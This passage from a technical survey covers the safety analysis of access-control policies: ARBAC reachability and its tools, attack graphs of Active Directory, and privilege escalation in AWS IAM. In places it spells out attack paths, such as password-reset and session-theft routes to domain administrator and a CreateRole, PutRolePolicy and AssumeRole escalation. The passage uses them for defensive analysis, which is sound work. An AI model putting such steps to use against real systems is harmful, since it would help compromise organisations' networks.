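ARBAC rules cannot create users or roles, so the number of states is finite and safety is decidable. Most analyses also assume *separate administration*, meaning the rules never change who the administrators are. The analysis then has to track only Bob's roles, because each condition tests only the roles of the user receiving the new role. With n roles, he can have 2ⁿ sets of roles. The office has eight possible sets, six of them reachable, while a policy with 1,363 roles has about 10⁴¹⁰ possible sets.

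Without separate administration, the analysis must also follow people who might become administrators. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato write in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that the only known method had been to track every user, which produces too many states for an effective tool. Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara show in *Cree* that it is enough to track the user in question and one user for each administrative role, and they credit Ferrara and colleagues with a similar limit. One user per administrative role is enough because users affect one another only by acting as administrators.

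Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues (2006) proved in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. Their proof draws partly on planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Each action has preconditions and changes some facts. In ARBAC, the facts are Bob's roles and the actions are assignments and revocations.

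As in access-matrix systems without creation, a search needs little memory, but the path may be very long. Here, this is because Bob may have to gain and lose the same role repeatedly. Suppose the office adds a fifth rule that lets Finance make anyone with both the Payroll and Trainee roles an Auditor. Bob must then become a trainee, stop being one, and become one again, and the shortest path to Auditor takes six steps.

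Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, examined which restrictions make the problem easier. Jayaraman and colleagues use three of their cases:

| Conditions | Revocation | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| positive only | allowed | polynomial |
| positive and negative | not allowed | NP-complete |
| positive and negative | allowed | PSPACE-complete |

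With only positive conditions, an algorithm can ignore revocation and give Bob every role the rules allow until nothing changes.

If nobody can revoke roles, Bob gains each role at most once, so every path is short and easy to check. Finding one can still be hard, because an early assignment may block a later one. Suppose Bob can get role A only if he lacks B, and B only if he lacks A. Once he has one, he can never get the other. With many such pairs, and further roles that depend on particular choices, finding a path means making choices that satisfy every condition at once. This is the *satisfiability* problem, which is NP-complete.

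Stoller and colleagues (2007) proved that ARBAC reachability is *fixed-parameter tractable* when the parameter is the number of *mixed* roles, which appear in both positive and negative conditions. This means that the running time is polynomial in the size of the input once the number of mixed roles is fixed. Trainee is the only mixed role in the office. Bob should keep any role that appears only in positive conditions and avoid any that appears only in negative ones, so the algorithm has to try combinations only for the mixed roles. Five mixed roles have 32 combinations, even if the policy has 1,000 roles in all.

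If each rule has at most one positive condition, the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of roles that nobody can revoke. However, Stoller and colleagues note that their algorithm is doubly exponential in this number, and for five such roles 2^(2⁵) is about four billion.

### Mohawk: starting with a small part of the policy

Mohawk, the tool developed by Jayaraman and colleagues, relies on the idea that only a few roles usually matter for any one question. It uses NuSMV, an existing *model checker*, which is a program that searches the reachable states of a system for one that breaks a stated requirement. Mohawk works as follows:

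1. It ranks the roles by how directly they affect the target. The target comes first, then the roles in the conditions for joining it, then the roles in the conditions for joining those.
2. It builds a small policy that contains only the target and the administrative roles.
3. It asks NuSMV whether the user can reach the target in this policy.
4. If the answer is yes, it reports the path. Otherwise it adds the next group of roles, along with the rules that mention only roles included so far, and asks again.
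5. If no relevant roles are left to add, it reports that it found no error.

In the office example, the first policy contains Payroll but no usable rules. The next policy adds Clerk and Trainee, and therefore all four rules. NuSMV then finds the path.

Each small policy is an under-approximation of the full one. It allows fewer changes, so any path found in it also exists in the full policy. Mohawk can establish that a policy is safe only after it has added every role that could affect the result.

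NuSMV can explore all reachable states or only paths up to a given length. The bounded search is often faster, but when it finds no path, that result is reliable only if the limit is high enough. With n roles, 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 steps are always enough, because a shortest path never returns to the same set of roles. Jayaraman and colleagues lower this limit by finding roles that need to change at most once, such as roles that nobody can revoke. Each such role adds one step to the limit instead of doubling it.

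For the four-rule office, their formula gives a limit of four, which is exactly the length of the shortest path. However, the formula can give too low a limit, because the other roles may have to change again after each single change. With the Auditor rule, Clerk and Payroll need to change only once, which leaves Trainee and Auditor in the exponent:

2²⁻¹ + 2 + 1 = 5.

The shortest path takes six steps, so a search limited to five would wrongly report that Bob can never become an auditor. This contradicts their theorem that Mohawk always gives the right answer, although it does not affect the mode that explores all states. An early report on the tool, *Automatic Error Finding in Access-Control Policies*, more modestly presented Mohawk as a way to find errors in larger policies by sacrificing completeness.

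### VAC and ASASP: policies as programs and formulas

VAC turns an ARBAC policy into a program, so that existing tools for finding bugs in software can analyse it. As *Vac* explains, it first prunes the policy by removing or combining rules. If the target turns out to be reachable within two steps during this stage, VAC stops and reports the path. Otherwise it translates the remaining policy into a program. For the office, the program could look like this:

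```
trainee, clerk, payroll = false
repeat
    choose one of these steps:
        trainee = true
        if trainee then clerk = true
        if clerk and not trainee then payroll = true
        trainee = false
until payroll
```

Bob can reach Payroll if and only if some series of choices makes the loop end.

VAC has a precise translation and an abstract one. An abstract analysis can be much faster because it discards detail, for instance by recording separately whether Bob could ever have each role. Without rule 4, it would find that Bob could be a clerk and could lack the Trainee role, so it would report a possible leak. The precise program shows that the two never hold at the same time, because every clerk is still a trainee.

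ASASP, developed at the Italian research institute FBK, represents policies as logical formulas. In *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies (Extended Version)* (2010), these formulas describe users, roles and permissions, and only the relation between users and roles can change. The search runs backwards from the target, and an *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, checks whether the formula for an earlier state fits the starting state. In the office, the steps are:

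1. Bob has Payroll.
2. Before rule 3, he has Clerk and lacks Trainee.
3. Before rule 4, he has Clerk, and may or may not have Trainee.
4. Before rule 2, he has Trainee.
5. Before rule 1, he needs no roles at all.

The last description fits Bob's starting state, so he can reach Payroll. One short formula can cover a huge number of states, since "Bob has Clerk" is true whatever other roles he has.

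There is little independent evidence about which of these tools is fastest. Ranise, Truong and Armando of FBK report that their model checker performs significantly better than Mohawk on very large policies, and FBK describes ASASP as competitive with Mohawk and VAC. Jayaraman and colleagues write that the published running times of an earlier program-based method from VAC's developers seemed orders of magnitude worse than Mohawk's, but they concede that the test policies may have differed.

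### Mohawk's experiments

Jayaraman and colleagues compared Mohawk with NuSMV alone and with RBAC-PAT, an earlier ARBAC tool by Gofman, Luo and colleagues that can search forwards from the start or backwards from the target. They ran each test on a laptop with 4 GB of memory and stopped any that ran for an hour. The table gives some of their results for path-limited searches and for RBAC-PAT's forward search. The table's random policies belong to the PSPACE-complete class.

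| Policy | Roles | Rules | NuSMV alone | RBAC-PAT | Mohawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 12 | 19 | 0.02 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| University | 20 | 266 | 0.03 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Bank, 10 branches | 343 | 2,226 | 19 s | over 1 h | 48 s |
| Bank, 30 branches | 1,023 | 6,666 | 1 min 13 s | over 1 h | 14 min 36 s |
| Bank, 40 branches | 1,363 | 8,885 | out of memory | over 1 h | out of memory |
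| Random | 4,000 | 20,000 | 1 min 49 s | 8 min 31 s | 1.7 s |
| Random | 40,000 | 200,000 | out of memory | over 1 h | 2 min 45 s |

Mohawk was by far the fastest on the large random policies. NuSMV run on its own was faster on the bank policies, but neither could handle 40 branches. When run on its own, NuSMV looked only for paths of up to ten steps, so it could find errors but not establish safety.

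Mohawk took almost 30 times as long on the smallest bank policy as on a random policy with more than ten times as many roles. It needed seven rounds of adding roles for the bank policy, compared with an average of two across all the tests. The number of roles is therefore a poor measure of how hard a policy is to analyze, and speed on random policies is a weak predictor of speed on real ones.

None of the policies came from a running system. The hospital and university were hypothetical, and each of their rules had at most one positive condition, which makes the problem easier. Jayaraman and colleagues designed the bank policy themselves for a case study, described in *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank* (2011). The security architect of a leading bank agreed that the example was realistic.

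In each division of the bank, an employee may have at most three of five roles. ARBAC conditions cannot express a numeric limit, so the policy needs six rules for each role. Each rule requires the employee to lack a different pair of the other four roles, so the employee can already have at most two. Jayaraman and colleagues then introduced an error for the tools to find by letting administrators assign four of the five roles in one division without any condition.

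They also chose the questions for the random policies so that the user could reach the target. Every test therefore had the answer "yes", and the running times measure how quickly the tools find an error, not how quickly they can show that a policy has none. The tests could reveal that a path limit was too low only if it made a tool miss one of these errors. The tests also do not show how often administrators make such errors in practice.

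### Cree: roles with time limits

Some organisations limit roles to certain hours. In an example by Shahen and colleagues, Bob is a surgeon in the mornings and a physician from 8 am to 5 pm. Alice can act as director once she has enabled that role for the day. Between 8 and 9 am, a director can do two things:

- remove anyone from Physician for the hours from 8 am to noon
- make a surgeon who is not a physician at those hours a consulting physician from 8 am to noon

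Alice can therefore remove Bob from Physician for the morning and then make him a consulting physician, but she cannot do the same for the afternoon because no rule assigns the role after noon.

Extending the removal rule to cover 8 am to 5 pm, as Shahen and colleagues suggest, would not prevent the morning assignment, because removing Bob from Physician for the whole day also removes him for the morning. The mistake concerns a role that someone has to lose, as in Mohawk's budget committee example.

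Shahen (2016), in *Automated Safety Analysis of Administrative Temporal Role-Based Access Control (ATRBAC) Policies*, describes an earlier tool, Mohawk+T, which translates time-limited policies into ordinary ones for Mohawk. Safety with time limits is still PSPACE-complete, so the translation is possible, but it proved slow for some policies. Cree instead translates the policy directly for NuSMV:

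1. Quick checks settle the easiest cases, for example if no rule assigns the target role at the hours in question.
2. Forward pruning removes rules that can never run, and backward pruning removes rules that cannot help anyone reach the target.
3. As in Mohawk, the search starts with a few rules and adds more if it finds no path.
4. Cree calculates a limit on the length of the path.
5. NuSMV searches for a path up to that length.

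The model has no clock because the hours repeat every day, so an administrator who needs a rule that works only between 8 and 9 am can always wait until then. For each period of the day, the model only has to record which roles each user has and which roles are enabled.

One of the quick checks is wrong as described. In Cree, everyone starts with no roles, and the check reports a policy safe if no assignment rule is open to everyone without conditions. But a user with no roles already meets any rule whose conditions are all negative. Suppose anyone can put a user into Payroll unless the user is a trainee, and can make a user a trainee unless the user is in Payroll. Both rules have conditions, so the check reports that Payroll is unreachable, yet a user with no roles can be added to it in one step.

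### Testing Cree against five earlier tools

Shahen and colleagues compared Cree with Mohawk+T and with two pairs of tools for time-limited policies. Uzun and colleagues developed one pair, TREDROLE and TREDRULE. Ranise, Truong and Armando presented the other, the ASASPTIME tools, in *Scalable and precise automated analysis of administrative temporal role-based access control* (2014).

| Policies | Main result |
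|---|---|
| random, from a generator by Uzun and colleagues | Cree within 0.5 s of three tools, and up to almost 6 s faster than Mohawk+T |
| 13 ARBAC policies with random time limits | all tools except the ASASPTIME pair finished within 1 s |
| hospital and university policies with administrative roles | Cree fastest or tied, except on one hospital policy, where it was slowest |
| Mohawk's random policies with a single period | Cree significantly faster than all the others |

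The first set of policies is a weak test. In the original generator, each role had a one-in-three chance of becoming a positive condition of a rule and the same chance of becoming a negative one. Shahen and colleagues noticed that almost every rule then had conditions, so no roles could be assigned and every policy was safe. They lowered both chances to one in five, which is still far too high. Everyone starts with no roles, so the first assignment must use a rule with no positive conditions. With 200 roles, the chance that a given rule has none is 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Practically all the new policies are therefore safe too, which explains why Cree could settle almost all of them with its quick checks.

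Shahen and colleagues conclude that Cree is no worse than any earlier tool on any input they tried. This conflicts with their results for the one hospital policy and with their remark that TREDROLE and TREDRULE were much faster on almost all the policies those tools could handle. Cree has a clearer advantage on large policies. On Mohawk's random policies with only positive conditions, Mohawk+T was the only earlier tool that could handle more than 20,000 roles and 80,000 rules.

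### Attributes instead of roles

*Attribute-based access control* (ABAC) grants or denies access based on facts about a user, such as department, job and location. A role is one attribute among several. Administrators still need rules for changing attributes, which raises the same question of whether changes under those rules can ever give Bob the combination of attributes he needs to open the payroll file.

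According to *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (2021), Jin and colleagues were the first to study reachability for user attributes, using a set of administrative rules called GURA. If each attribute has finitely many possible values, an analyst can treat each attribute-value pair, such as "department: finance", much like a role, and the number of states is finite, as in ARBAC.

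The 2021 paper considers users who also receive attributes from groups, because group attributes can change the answer. Suppose Bob is a trainee and a clerk only because he belongs to a group that provides both attributes. If he leaves the group, he loses both, so he can never be a clerk who is not a trainee. Under the office's rule 3, he would never reach Payroll, although he could if Personnel assigned the two attributes separately.

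Safety becomes undecidable if attributes can take infinitely many values. The 2021 paper cites this result for a version of ARBAC whose roles have unbounded parameters, such as the branch number in "clerk at branch 18". These parameters can provide the unlimited storage that a fixed set of roles lacks. Rajkumar and Sandhu found the same division between finite and infinite attributes in usage control.

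The bank policy that Jayaraman and colleagues tested repeats the same 34 roles for every branch. A policy with parameters could state them once and would be much shorter. Safety remains decidable as long as the list of branches is finite, because an analyst can expand the policy into ordinary roles. But neither Mohawk nor NuSMV alone could analyse the expanded policy for 40 branches.

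## Attack graphs of directory services in use

Jayaraman and colleagues tested Mohawk only on invented policies, whereas an *attack graph* describes a running system. A program collects data on the accounts, machines and rights in a company's network and draws an edge wherever control of one gives control of another. Administrators and attackers can then check whether a path leads from an ordinary account to the most powerful ones.

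### The privilege graph

*Privilege Graph* (Dacier and Deswarte, 1994) extends the Typed Access Matrix to handle users who can take over whole sets of rights at once. In one example, Bob does not know how to write the file of commands that his Unix computer runs when it starts its window system, so he links his file to Alice's. The computer then runs her file under his account, so Alice can gain most of Bob's rights by adding a malicious command to it.

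The Typed Access Matrix records such a takeover one right at a time. Suppose 100 users form a chain, each can at first read 1,000 files that the others can't, and each can acquire all the read rights of the next. Reaching the final state then takes 1,000 × 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950,000 commands. If each user instead has a single pointer to the next, 99 commands are enough, and a search can follow the pointers to find who can read what.

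The privilege graph generalises these pointers. Each node is a set of rights, such as "everything Bob can read", and an edge from one node to another means that anyone who can acquire the first set can acquire the second. Because a node describes its rights rather than listing them, it also covers files that Bob gains access to later. Answering the safety question then means searching for a path from one node to another.

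This works well only if the rules never test the rights that the edges transfer. Otherwise, the program has to look for other paths before it can tell whether an edge exists. Dacier and Deswarte argued that real Unix systems often meet this condition, and they built a prototype that derived the graph from a system's file permissions.

### How far a stolen login spreads

When Alice logs in to a Windows network, her machine stores a ticket that lets it act for her on other machines without asking for her password again. Someone who breaks into her machine can use the ticket to take over every machine she administers, then collect the tickets of anyone logged in to those machines. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) called this an *identity snowball attack* in *Heat-ray* and measured how far it could spread in one large organisation.

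Their graph has nodes for machines, accounts and security groups, and four kinds of edge:

- from a machine to each account that logged in to it
- from an account to each group it belongs to
- from an account to each machine it administers
- from a group to each machine its members administer

The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, joined by about 4.5 million edges. Over 80% of the edges were group memberships. Dunagan and colleagues sampled 1,000 machines on which someone had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

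The graph ignores when each login happened and so assumes that users keep returning to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that tickets disappear at once and no login recurs. Across a sample of 100 starting machines, the median attacker still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

### BloodHound and the path to domain administrator

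Active Directory is the Microsoft service that stores the accounts, computers and groups of a Windows network and controls what each may do. BloodHound, a tool first released in 2016, draws attack graphs of Active Directory networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes how a program called SharpHound scans the network and BloodHound turns the results into nodes and edges. The edges include memberships, logins and administrator rights, as well as rights to change other rights. For example, one right lets its holder reset another account's password, and another lets its holder rewrite the list of who may control an object.

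The following network has five nodes. Bob works on the help desk, Carol is a domain administrator, and PC-7 is a workstation that Carol has logged in to. The group Domain Admins controls the whole network.

| From | Edge | To | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | member of | Helpdesk | use the group's rights |
| Helpdesk | administers | PC-7 | take over the workstation |
| PC-7 | has a session of | Carol | copy Carol's login from memory |
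| Helpdesk | can reset the password of | Carol | set a new password and log in as Carol |
| Carol | member of | Domain Admins | control the network |

A program can check whether someone who steals Bob's password can control the network by marking Bob, then repeatedly marking every node that has an edge from a marked node, until there are no new nodes to mark. It marks Helpdesk, then PC-7 and Carol, then Domain Admins, so the thief can control the network. This is ordinary graph reachability, and the program needs to follow each edge only once. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) describes BloodHound's core function as showing the path with the fewest steps. Here that path has three steps and uses the password reset.

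*State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report by SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, stresses how quickly the number of paths grows. If every node leads directly to every other, ten nodes have 3,628,800 paths that visit each node once. But the search does not have to list them, because the graph has only 90 edges. The number of paths is also a poor measure of danger, since removing one edge may destroy thousands of paths and still leave one that is just as useful to an attacker.

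### Comparison with take and grant

To an attacker, most of these edges work like take edges. Whoever controls Helpdesk can reset Carol's password and acquire all her rights. The right to add members to a group is more like grant, because its holder can give the group's rights to any account. An attacker who has this right will add an account they already control, so they also gain rights by following this edge.

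Unlike can.share, the search never follows an edge backwards, because an attack graph assumes that nobody knowingly helps the attacker. In Alice's original office, can.share is true for the helper and the payroll file. An attack graph would have no edge leading to Alice, so a search from the helper would not reach the file. The theft test is also negative here, although it allows everyone except the original holders to pass the right on.

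Attack graphs are easy to search partly because they leave out much of the full safety problem. For example, they contain only accounts and groups that already exist. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that VMware's ESXi servers, which run virtual machines, gave full control to any group in the directory named "ESX Admins". Anyone allowed to create groups could create one with that name and join it. If the group did not exist yet, a graph of existing groups would have no node for it and therefore no path through it.

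The search also omits deletion. In the search, attackers keep everything they gain and no step requires them to lack a right, so it cannot represent the office rule that Bob must stop being a trainee before he can join Payroll.

When an attack requires several rights, BloodHound combines them into one edge. The DCSync attack, for example, copies password data by imitating one of the directory's servers, and it needs two permissions. SpecterOps explains that BloodHound records each permission as an edge that the path search ignores. If the same account or group has both permissions, BloodHound adds another edge that the search can follow.

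BloodHound may miss an attack that requires two permissions if it combines only permissions that one user already has. Suppose Bob has one of the two permissions and can add himself to a group that has the other. Nobody has both when BloodHound scans the network, but Bob can carry out the attack once he joins the group. A program could find this path by adding the new memberships, recalculating the combined edges and repeating until nothing changes, much as Sandhu's algorithms do for typed models.

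### Measurements from real networks

Microsoft recommends dividing a network into tiers. Tier 0 contains the domain administrators and the servers that run the directory, and nothing in a lower tier should control anything in Tier 0. Tier 0 administrators should also never log in to lower-tier machines, because Windows can leave their credentials in memory. Carol broke this rule when she logged in to PC-7. Ngo writes that administrators gradually depart from these rules as they grant too many rights under pressure or forget to remove old ones.

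The evidence on how often this leads to a path varies in quality:

| Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| From 981 of 1,000 sampled machines, an attacker could reach over 1,000 others | Dunagan and colleagues, peer-reviewed, one organisation in 2007 |
| About 70% of users in surveyed networks had a path to Tier 0 | Atkinson (2025), as cited by Ngo |
| Penetration testers fully compromised up to 82% of the networks they assessed | a 2020 survey by Enterprise Management Associates, as cited by Ngo |
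| 70% of environments copied their most powerful administrator roles between the company's own directory and the cloud | SpecterOps, from its own analysis in 2024 |

One of the 70% figures counts users and the other counts whole environments. Ngo does not explain how Atkinson chose the networks. Atkinson appears to be the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, which sells software for finding and removing such paths. If so, the figure comes from a vendor whose customers may not be typical.

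The peer-reviewed result is more detailed but old, and it concerns a single organisation. Dunagan and colleagues counted the machines within an attacker's reach and named no particular target, so their result does not show what share of accounts could gain the highest privileges. Their graph seems typical in size, since Ngo writes that real Active Directory graphs commonly have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges.

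In a survey that SpecterOps (2026) commissioned from the research firm Omdia, 35% of organisations said they had fully implemented a system for managing attack paths, up from 21% in 2025. These figures are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of how many paths remain.

### Choosing which edges to remove

A *minimum cut* is the smallest set of edges whose removal separates one node from another, and a fast algorithm can find it. In the five-node network, removing one edge is enough, either Bob's membership of Helpdesk or Carol's membership of Domain Admins. But Bob and Carol may both need those memberships for their work. The next best choice is to remove two edges, namely the right to reset Carol's password and her session on PC-7.

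Dunagan and colleagues had no single target to protect, so their program, Heat-ray, looks for a *sparsest cut*, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. Finding the sparsest cut is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates it by sampling shortest paths and favouring edges that lie on many of them. It proposes removing individual edges or groups of edges, such as all the logins of one powerful account. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the program uses these decisions to estimate which other edges people can do without.

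In the 2007 graph, an attacker could reach over 1,000 other machines from 981 of the sampled machines. Ten rounds of changes reduced that number to 41. The first round reduced it to 453 with 78 changes. Nine of these removed administrator rights from very large groups, and the rest changed automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with powerful accounts. Later rounds mostly restricted where administrators could log in.

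All ten rounds took less than three hours, most of it spent examining proposals. Dunagan and colleagues accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, although their breakdown by type adds up to 2,217 changes. For comparison, they tried simple rules that targeted large groups with many administrator rights and powerful accounts with many logins. Together, these rules still left over 240 dangerous starting points.

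However, Dunagan and colleagues judged the proposals by guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. The fall to 41 is a calculation on the graph with the accepted edges removed, and does not show whether the organisation could make every change without disrupting anyone's work.

Later research lets the defender block only a fixed number of edges. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms* treats this problem as a game and proves that it is hard in general, but uses the structure of practical Active Directory graphs to find optimal plans. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) also studies plans that choose the blocked edges at random. Blocking here means either revoking access or monitoring it, and may require an audit first. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program*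 (2022) adds an evolutionary search that maintains a varied collection of blocking plans.

Ngo points out that most such methods assume the program already knows which edges administrators will agree to remove. In his alternative, the administrator sees one attack path at a time and chooses an edge on it to remove. In the five-node network, the first path might be the one through the password reset. If the administrator removes the reset right, the path through PC-7 comes next, and removing Carol's session there leaves no attack path after two choices. An administrator who could do without Bob's membership would need to make only one choice.

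Minimising the expected number of questions is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Ngo therefore also developed faster approximate methods. The best one restricts the choices that an exact algorithm would consider. A method based on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, asked more questions on average but could answer quickly once trained.

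If administrators cannot remove enough edges, they can place *honeypots*, decoys that raise an alarm when attacked. Choosing the best places is NP-hard when attackers can recognise the decoys. When a network changes over time, Ngo's method groups similar snapshots of the graph and plans for a representative of each group. In tests, it ran quickly on large graphs and gave near-optimal results. These tests compare algorithms by their effect on modelled attackers, who may behave differently from real ones.

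### False paths and missing edges

Attack graphs are rarely as accurate as the can.share test requires. They may include paths that nobody could use and lack edges that would complete a usable path, so neither a yes nor a no from the test is certain.

Sessions cause both kinds of error. If Carol logs in to PC-7 only in emergencies, most scans will miss that edge, while a scan during an emergency will include an edge that soon disappears. Ngo uses many snapshots because plans based on just one become less effective as the network changes.

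The other data can be wrong too, because Heat-ray's sources checked administrator rights only periodically and a machine already under an attacker's control could report false settings. The attacker could not hide who had logged in to that machine, though, because those records came from the server that issued the tickets.

Even when every edge is correct, a firewall may block a step or a monitoring system may catch the attacker. Dacier and Deswarte had suggested weighting each edge by how likely the transfer was. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) gives each edge one probability that the defender detects the attacker, which ends the attack, and another that the step fails undetected, after which the attacker can try another edge. If each step in the five-node network had a 5% chance of detection and a 15% chance of failure,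 the three-step path would succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 51%, and the four-step path with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The ranking of paths then depends on how well someone can estimate these probabilities.

BloodHound has in the past both reported false attack paths and missed real ones. It used to treat trust between two domains, which are separately administered parts of a directory, as an edge that attackers could follow. SpecterOps says that this often produced false paths. Trust lets users of one domain identify themselves in another, but they still need permission to do anything there. The company has since redesigned how the graph represents trust.

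Missing edges are harder to notice. BloodHound began with three kinds of node and a few kinds of edge, and by 2025 it had over 30 kinds of node and more than 130 kinds of edge. Some of the additions cover the service that issues digital certificates, and others cover Entra ID, Microsoft's directory for cloud accounts. At first, the graph had no edges between Entra ID and Active Directory. SpecterOps then added edges between a person's linked accounts in the two directories, because a password stolen from one account may work on the other. Some networks in which BloodHound had found no path to domain administrator turned out to have many that went from Active Directory into Entra ID and back.

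## Escalation paths in cloud identity policies

An attack graph of a directory contains only the accounts and rights that exist when someone scans the network. In a cloud service, an attacker with sufficient permissions can create a new identity and write its policy, so an escalation path may pass through an identity that does not exist yet. It therefore helps to separate what the present policy allows from the safety question of what the policy can become.

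Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and other services, and controls access to them through a system called Identity and Access Management (IAM).

### Statements, policies and roles

An IAM policy is a list of statements. As Shevrin and Margalit (2023) explain in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, such as reading files in a *bucket* (a storage container). A statement may also set conditions, such as which network a request comes from. Some statements also name the *principals* they apply to, which are users, roles or services. Names can include wildcards, so `payroll/*` covers every file whose name begins with `payroll/`.

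AWS refuses a request unless some statement allows it and none denies it. The relevant statements may be in several policies:

| Type of policy | Where it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based | a user, group or role | grants rights to that identity |
| Resource-based | a resource, such as a bucket | grants others rights over that resource |
| Permissions boundary | a user or role | limits what identity-based policies can grant |
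| Service control policy | one or more accounts | limits what anyone in them can do |
| Session policy | one temporary login | limits that login |

An *account* contains a customer's resources and identities. If the principal and the resource are in the same account, an allow on either side is usually enough. If they are in different accounts, both sides must allow the request. *SkyEye* (2025) notes that accurately determining a principal's permissions requires considering all these layers together.

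A *role* is an identity that users and programs can take on, or *assume*. Its *trust policy* lists who may assume it, and anyone who does receives temporary credentials with the role's rights.

Programs also use roles. A function that AWS runs on demand has a role, and a virtual machine can have one. Someone who can replace a function's code and run it can make it print the role's credentials. Someone who can start a new virtual machine, give it a powerful role and log in can also get that role's credentials. Choosing the role that a machine or function receives requires a separate AWS permission, PassRole.

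Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, use the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One as an example. In their account, the attacker controlled a virtual machine whose role could assume a second role, and the second role could read the bank's stored files. The breach exposed over 100 million customer records. The attacker did not have to change any policy, because the existing policies already allowed both steps.

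### An escalation in three steps

In Shevrin and Margalit's main example, an attacker has stolen the credentials of a role called dept2/Admin. Its policy allows every action with "Role" in its name on roles whose names begin with `dept2/`. A deny statement prevents it from using these actions on itself. The attacker can still escape its limits:

| Step | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CreateRole | creates a role called dept2/New, which the attacker may assume |
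| 2 | PutRolePolicy | **changes the policy** so that dept2/New has administrator rights |
| 3 | AssumeRole | gives the attacker the credentials of dept2/New |

The attacker's target is a bucket of classified files. The bucket's own policy lets roles whose names begin with `dept1/` read the files and denies everyone else. As dept2/New, the attacker deletes that policy and then reads the files. Even if nobody could delete the policy, dept2/New could create a role called dept1/New, assume it, and read the files, because the policy allows any role with the `dept1/` prefix.

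The second step could not happen in a take-grant system, where a creator can give a new subject only rights that the creator holds or can obtain. PutRolePolicy requires only the right to edit the role's policy, and the new policy can include rights that the editor never had. A permissions boundary or a service control policy can limit the role's resulting rights, provided the attacker cannot change those controls too.

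Removing the bucket's deny statement also gives the attacker access to the files, so an analysis that ignores deletions can miss leaks, as it can in administrative role-based access control.

### What the present policy allows

Amazon's Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. In one of their examples, a statement lets teaching assistants read an exam and its answers. With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the statement becomes

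p = "tas" ∧ a = "getObject" ∧ (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" ∨ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf").

The formula is true for exactly the requests that the statement covers. If a policy has allow statements A₁, A₂, … and deny statements D₁, D₂, …, it permits the requests for which

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

is true.

Zelkova checks a policy by comparing it with a second policy that sets a limit on acceptable access. The solver searches for a request that the first policy allows and the second denies. If there is none, the first policy stays within the limit.

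Suppose the limit is that only students and teaching assistants may read the course's files. Another example policy lets everyone read them, except that students may not read the answers. It fails the check because a stranger could read the exam. The solver can analyze all possible requests at once, which is necessary because there are too many to try one by one.

Wildcards make this problem PSPACE-complete. Even so, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. In 2018 it handled between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. Amazon has since reached a billion solver calls a day, although one question can involve several solvers.

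According to a post on the AWS Security Blog, Zelkova analyses "the future consequences of policies". These are consequences for future requests under a fixed policy. Zelkova could confirm that dept2/Admin cannot read the classified files but can edit the policies of other dept2 roles, but it would not combine these two facts into an attack.

### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and its separate answers do not always combine correctly. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) gives an example with a bucket in one account and a role in another. The bucket's policy grants access to the role's account as a whole, and a policy in that account grants that access to the role. AWS allows the role's request, but an analysis of the bucket's policy alone finds no permission for the role because the policy names only the account.

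Barnett and colleagues' program, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, models this delegation by querying Zelkova separately about the role and the account. They tested it on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and its results matched those of the real authorization engine every time. The tests also revealed two cases that Amazon's documentation had described incompletely. The tests varied whether each policy allowed or denied a request but not how the policy was written, since the researchers relied on Zelkova to analyze the policy text.

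The program answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. In 2025 it was an internal service that handled about two million requests a week. One Amazon tool used it to find everyone who could reach sensitive customer data, and another used it to check proposed service control policies before they took effect. Barnett and colleagues were building tools that would let customers audit access within their own accounts and organisations.

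### Access Analyzer

Zelkova's users have to decide which questions to ask it. IAM Access Analyzer, a service for AWS customers, removes that step by summarising who has access. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the method, which turns a policy into a short list of positive statements.

Suppose a policy allows requests from networks A and B, and any request from company 2. It also denies requests from network B unless they come from company 1. The summary has three findings:

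- anyone on network A has access
- company 2 has access
- company 1 has access from network B

The second finding is slightly too broad because the policy denies company 2 access from network B. The summary therefore over-approximates the policy, but it is easier to read than an exact list.

As first designed, Access Analyzer reported access by principals outside a customer's account or organisation. It reran the analysis whenever a policy changed, so it could detect a dangerous change soon after it happened but did not predict it. The attack through dept2/Admin would have produced no finding, because it stays within one account.

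### Searching for what the policy can become

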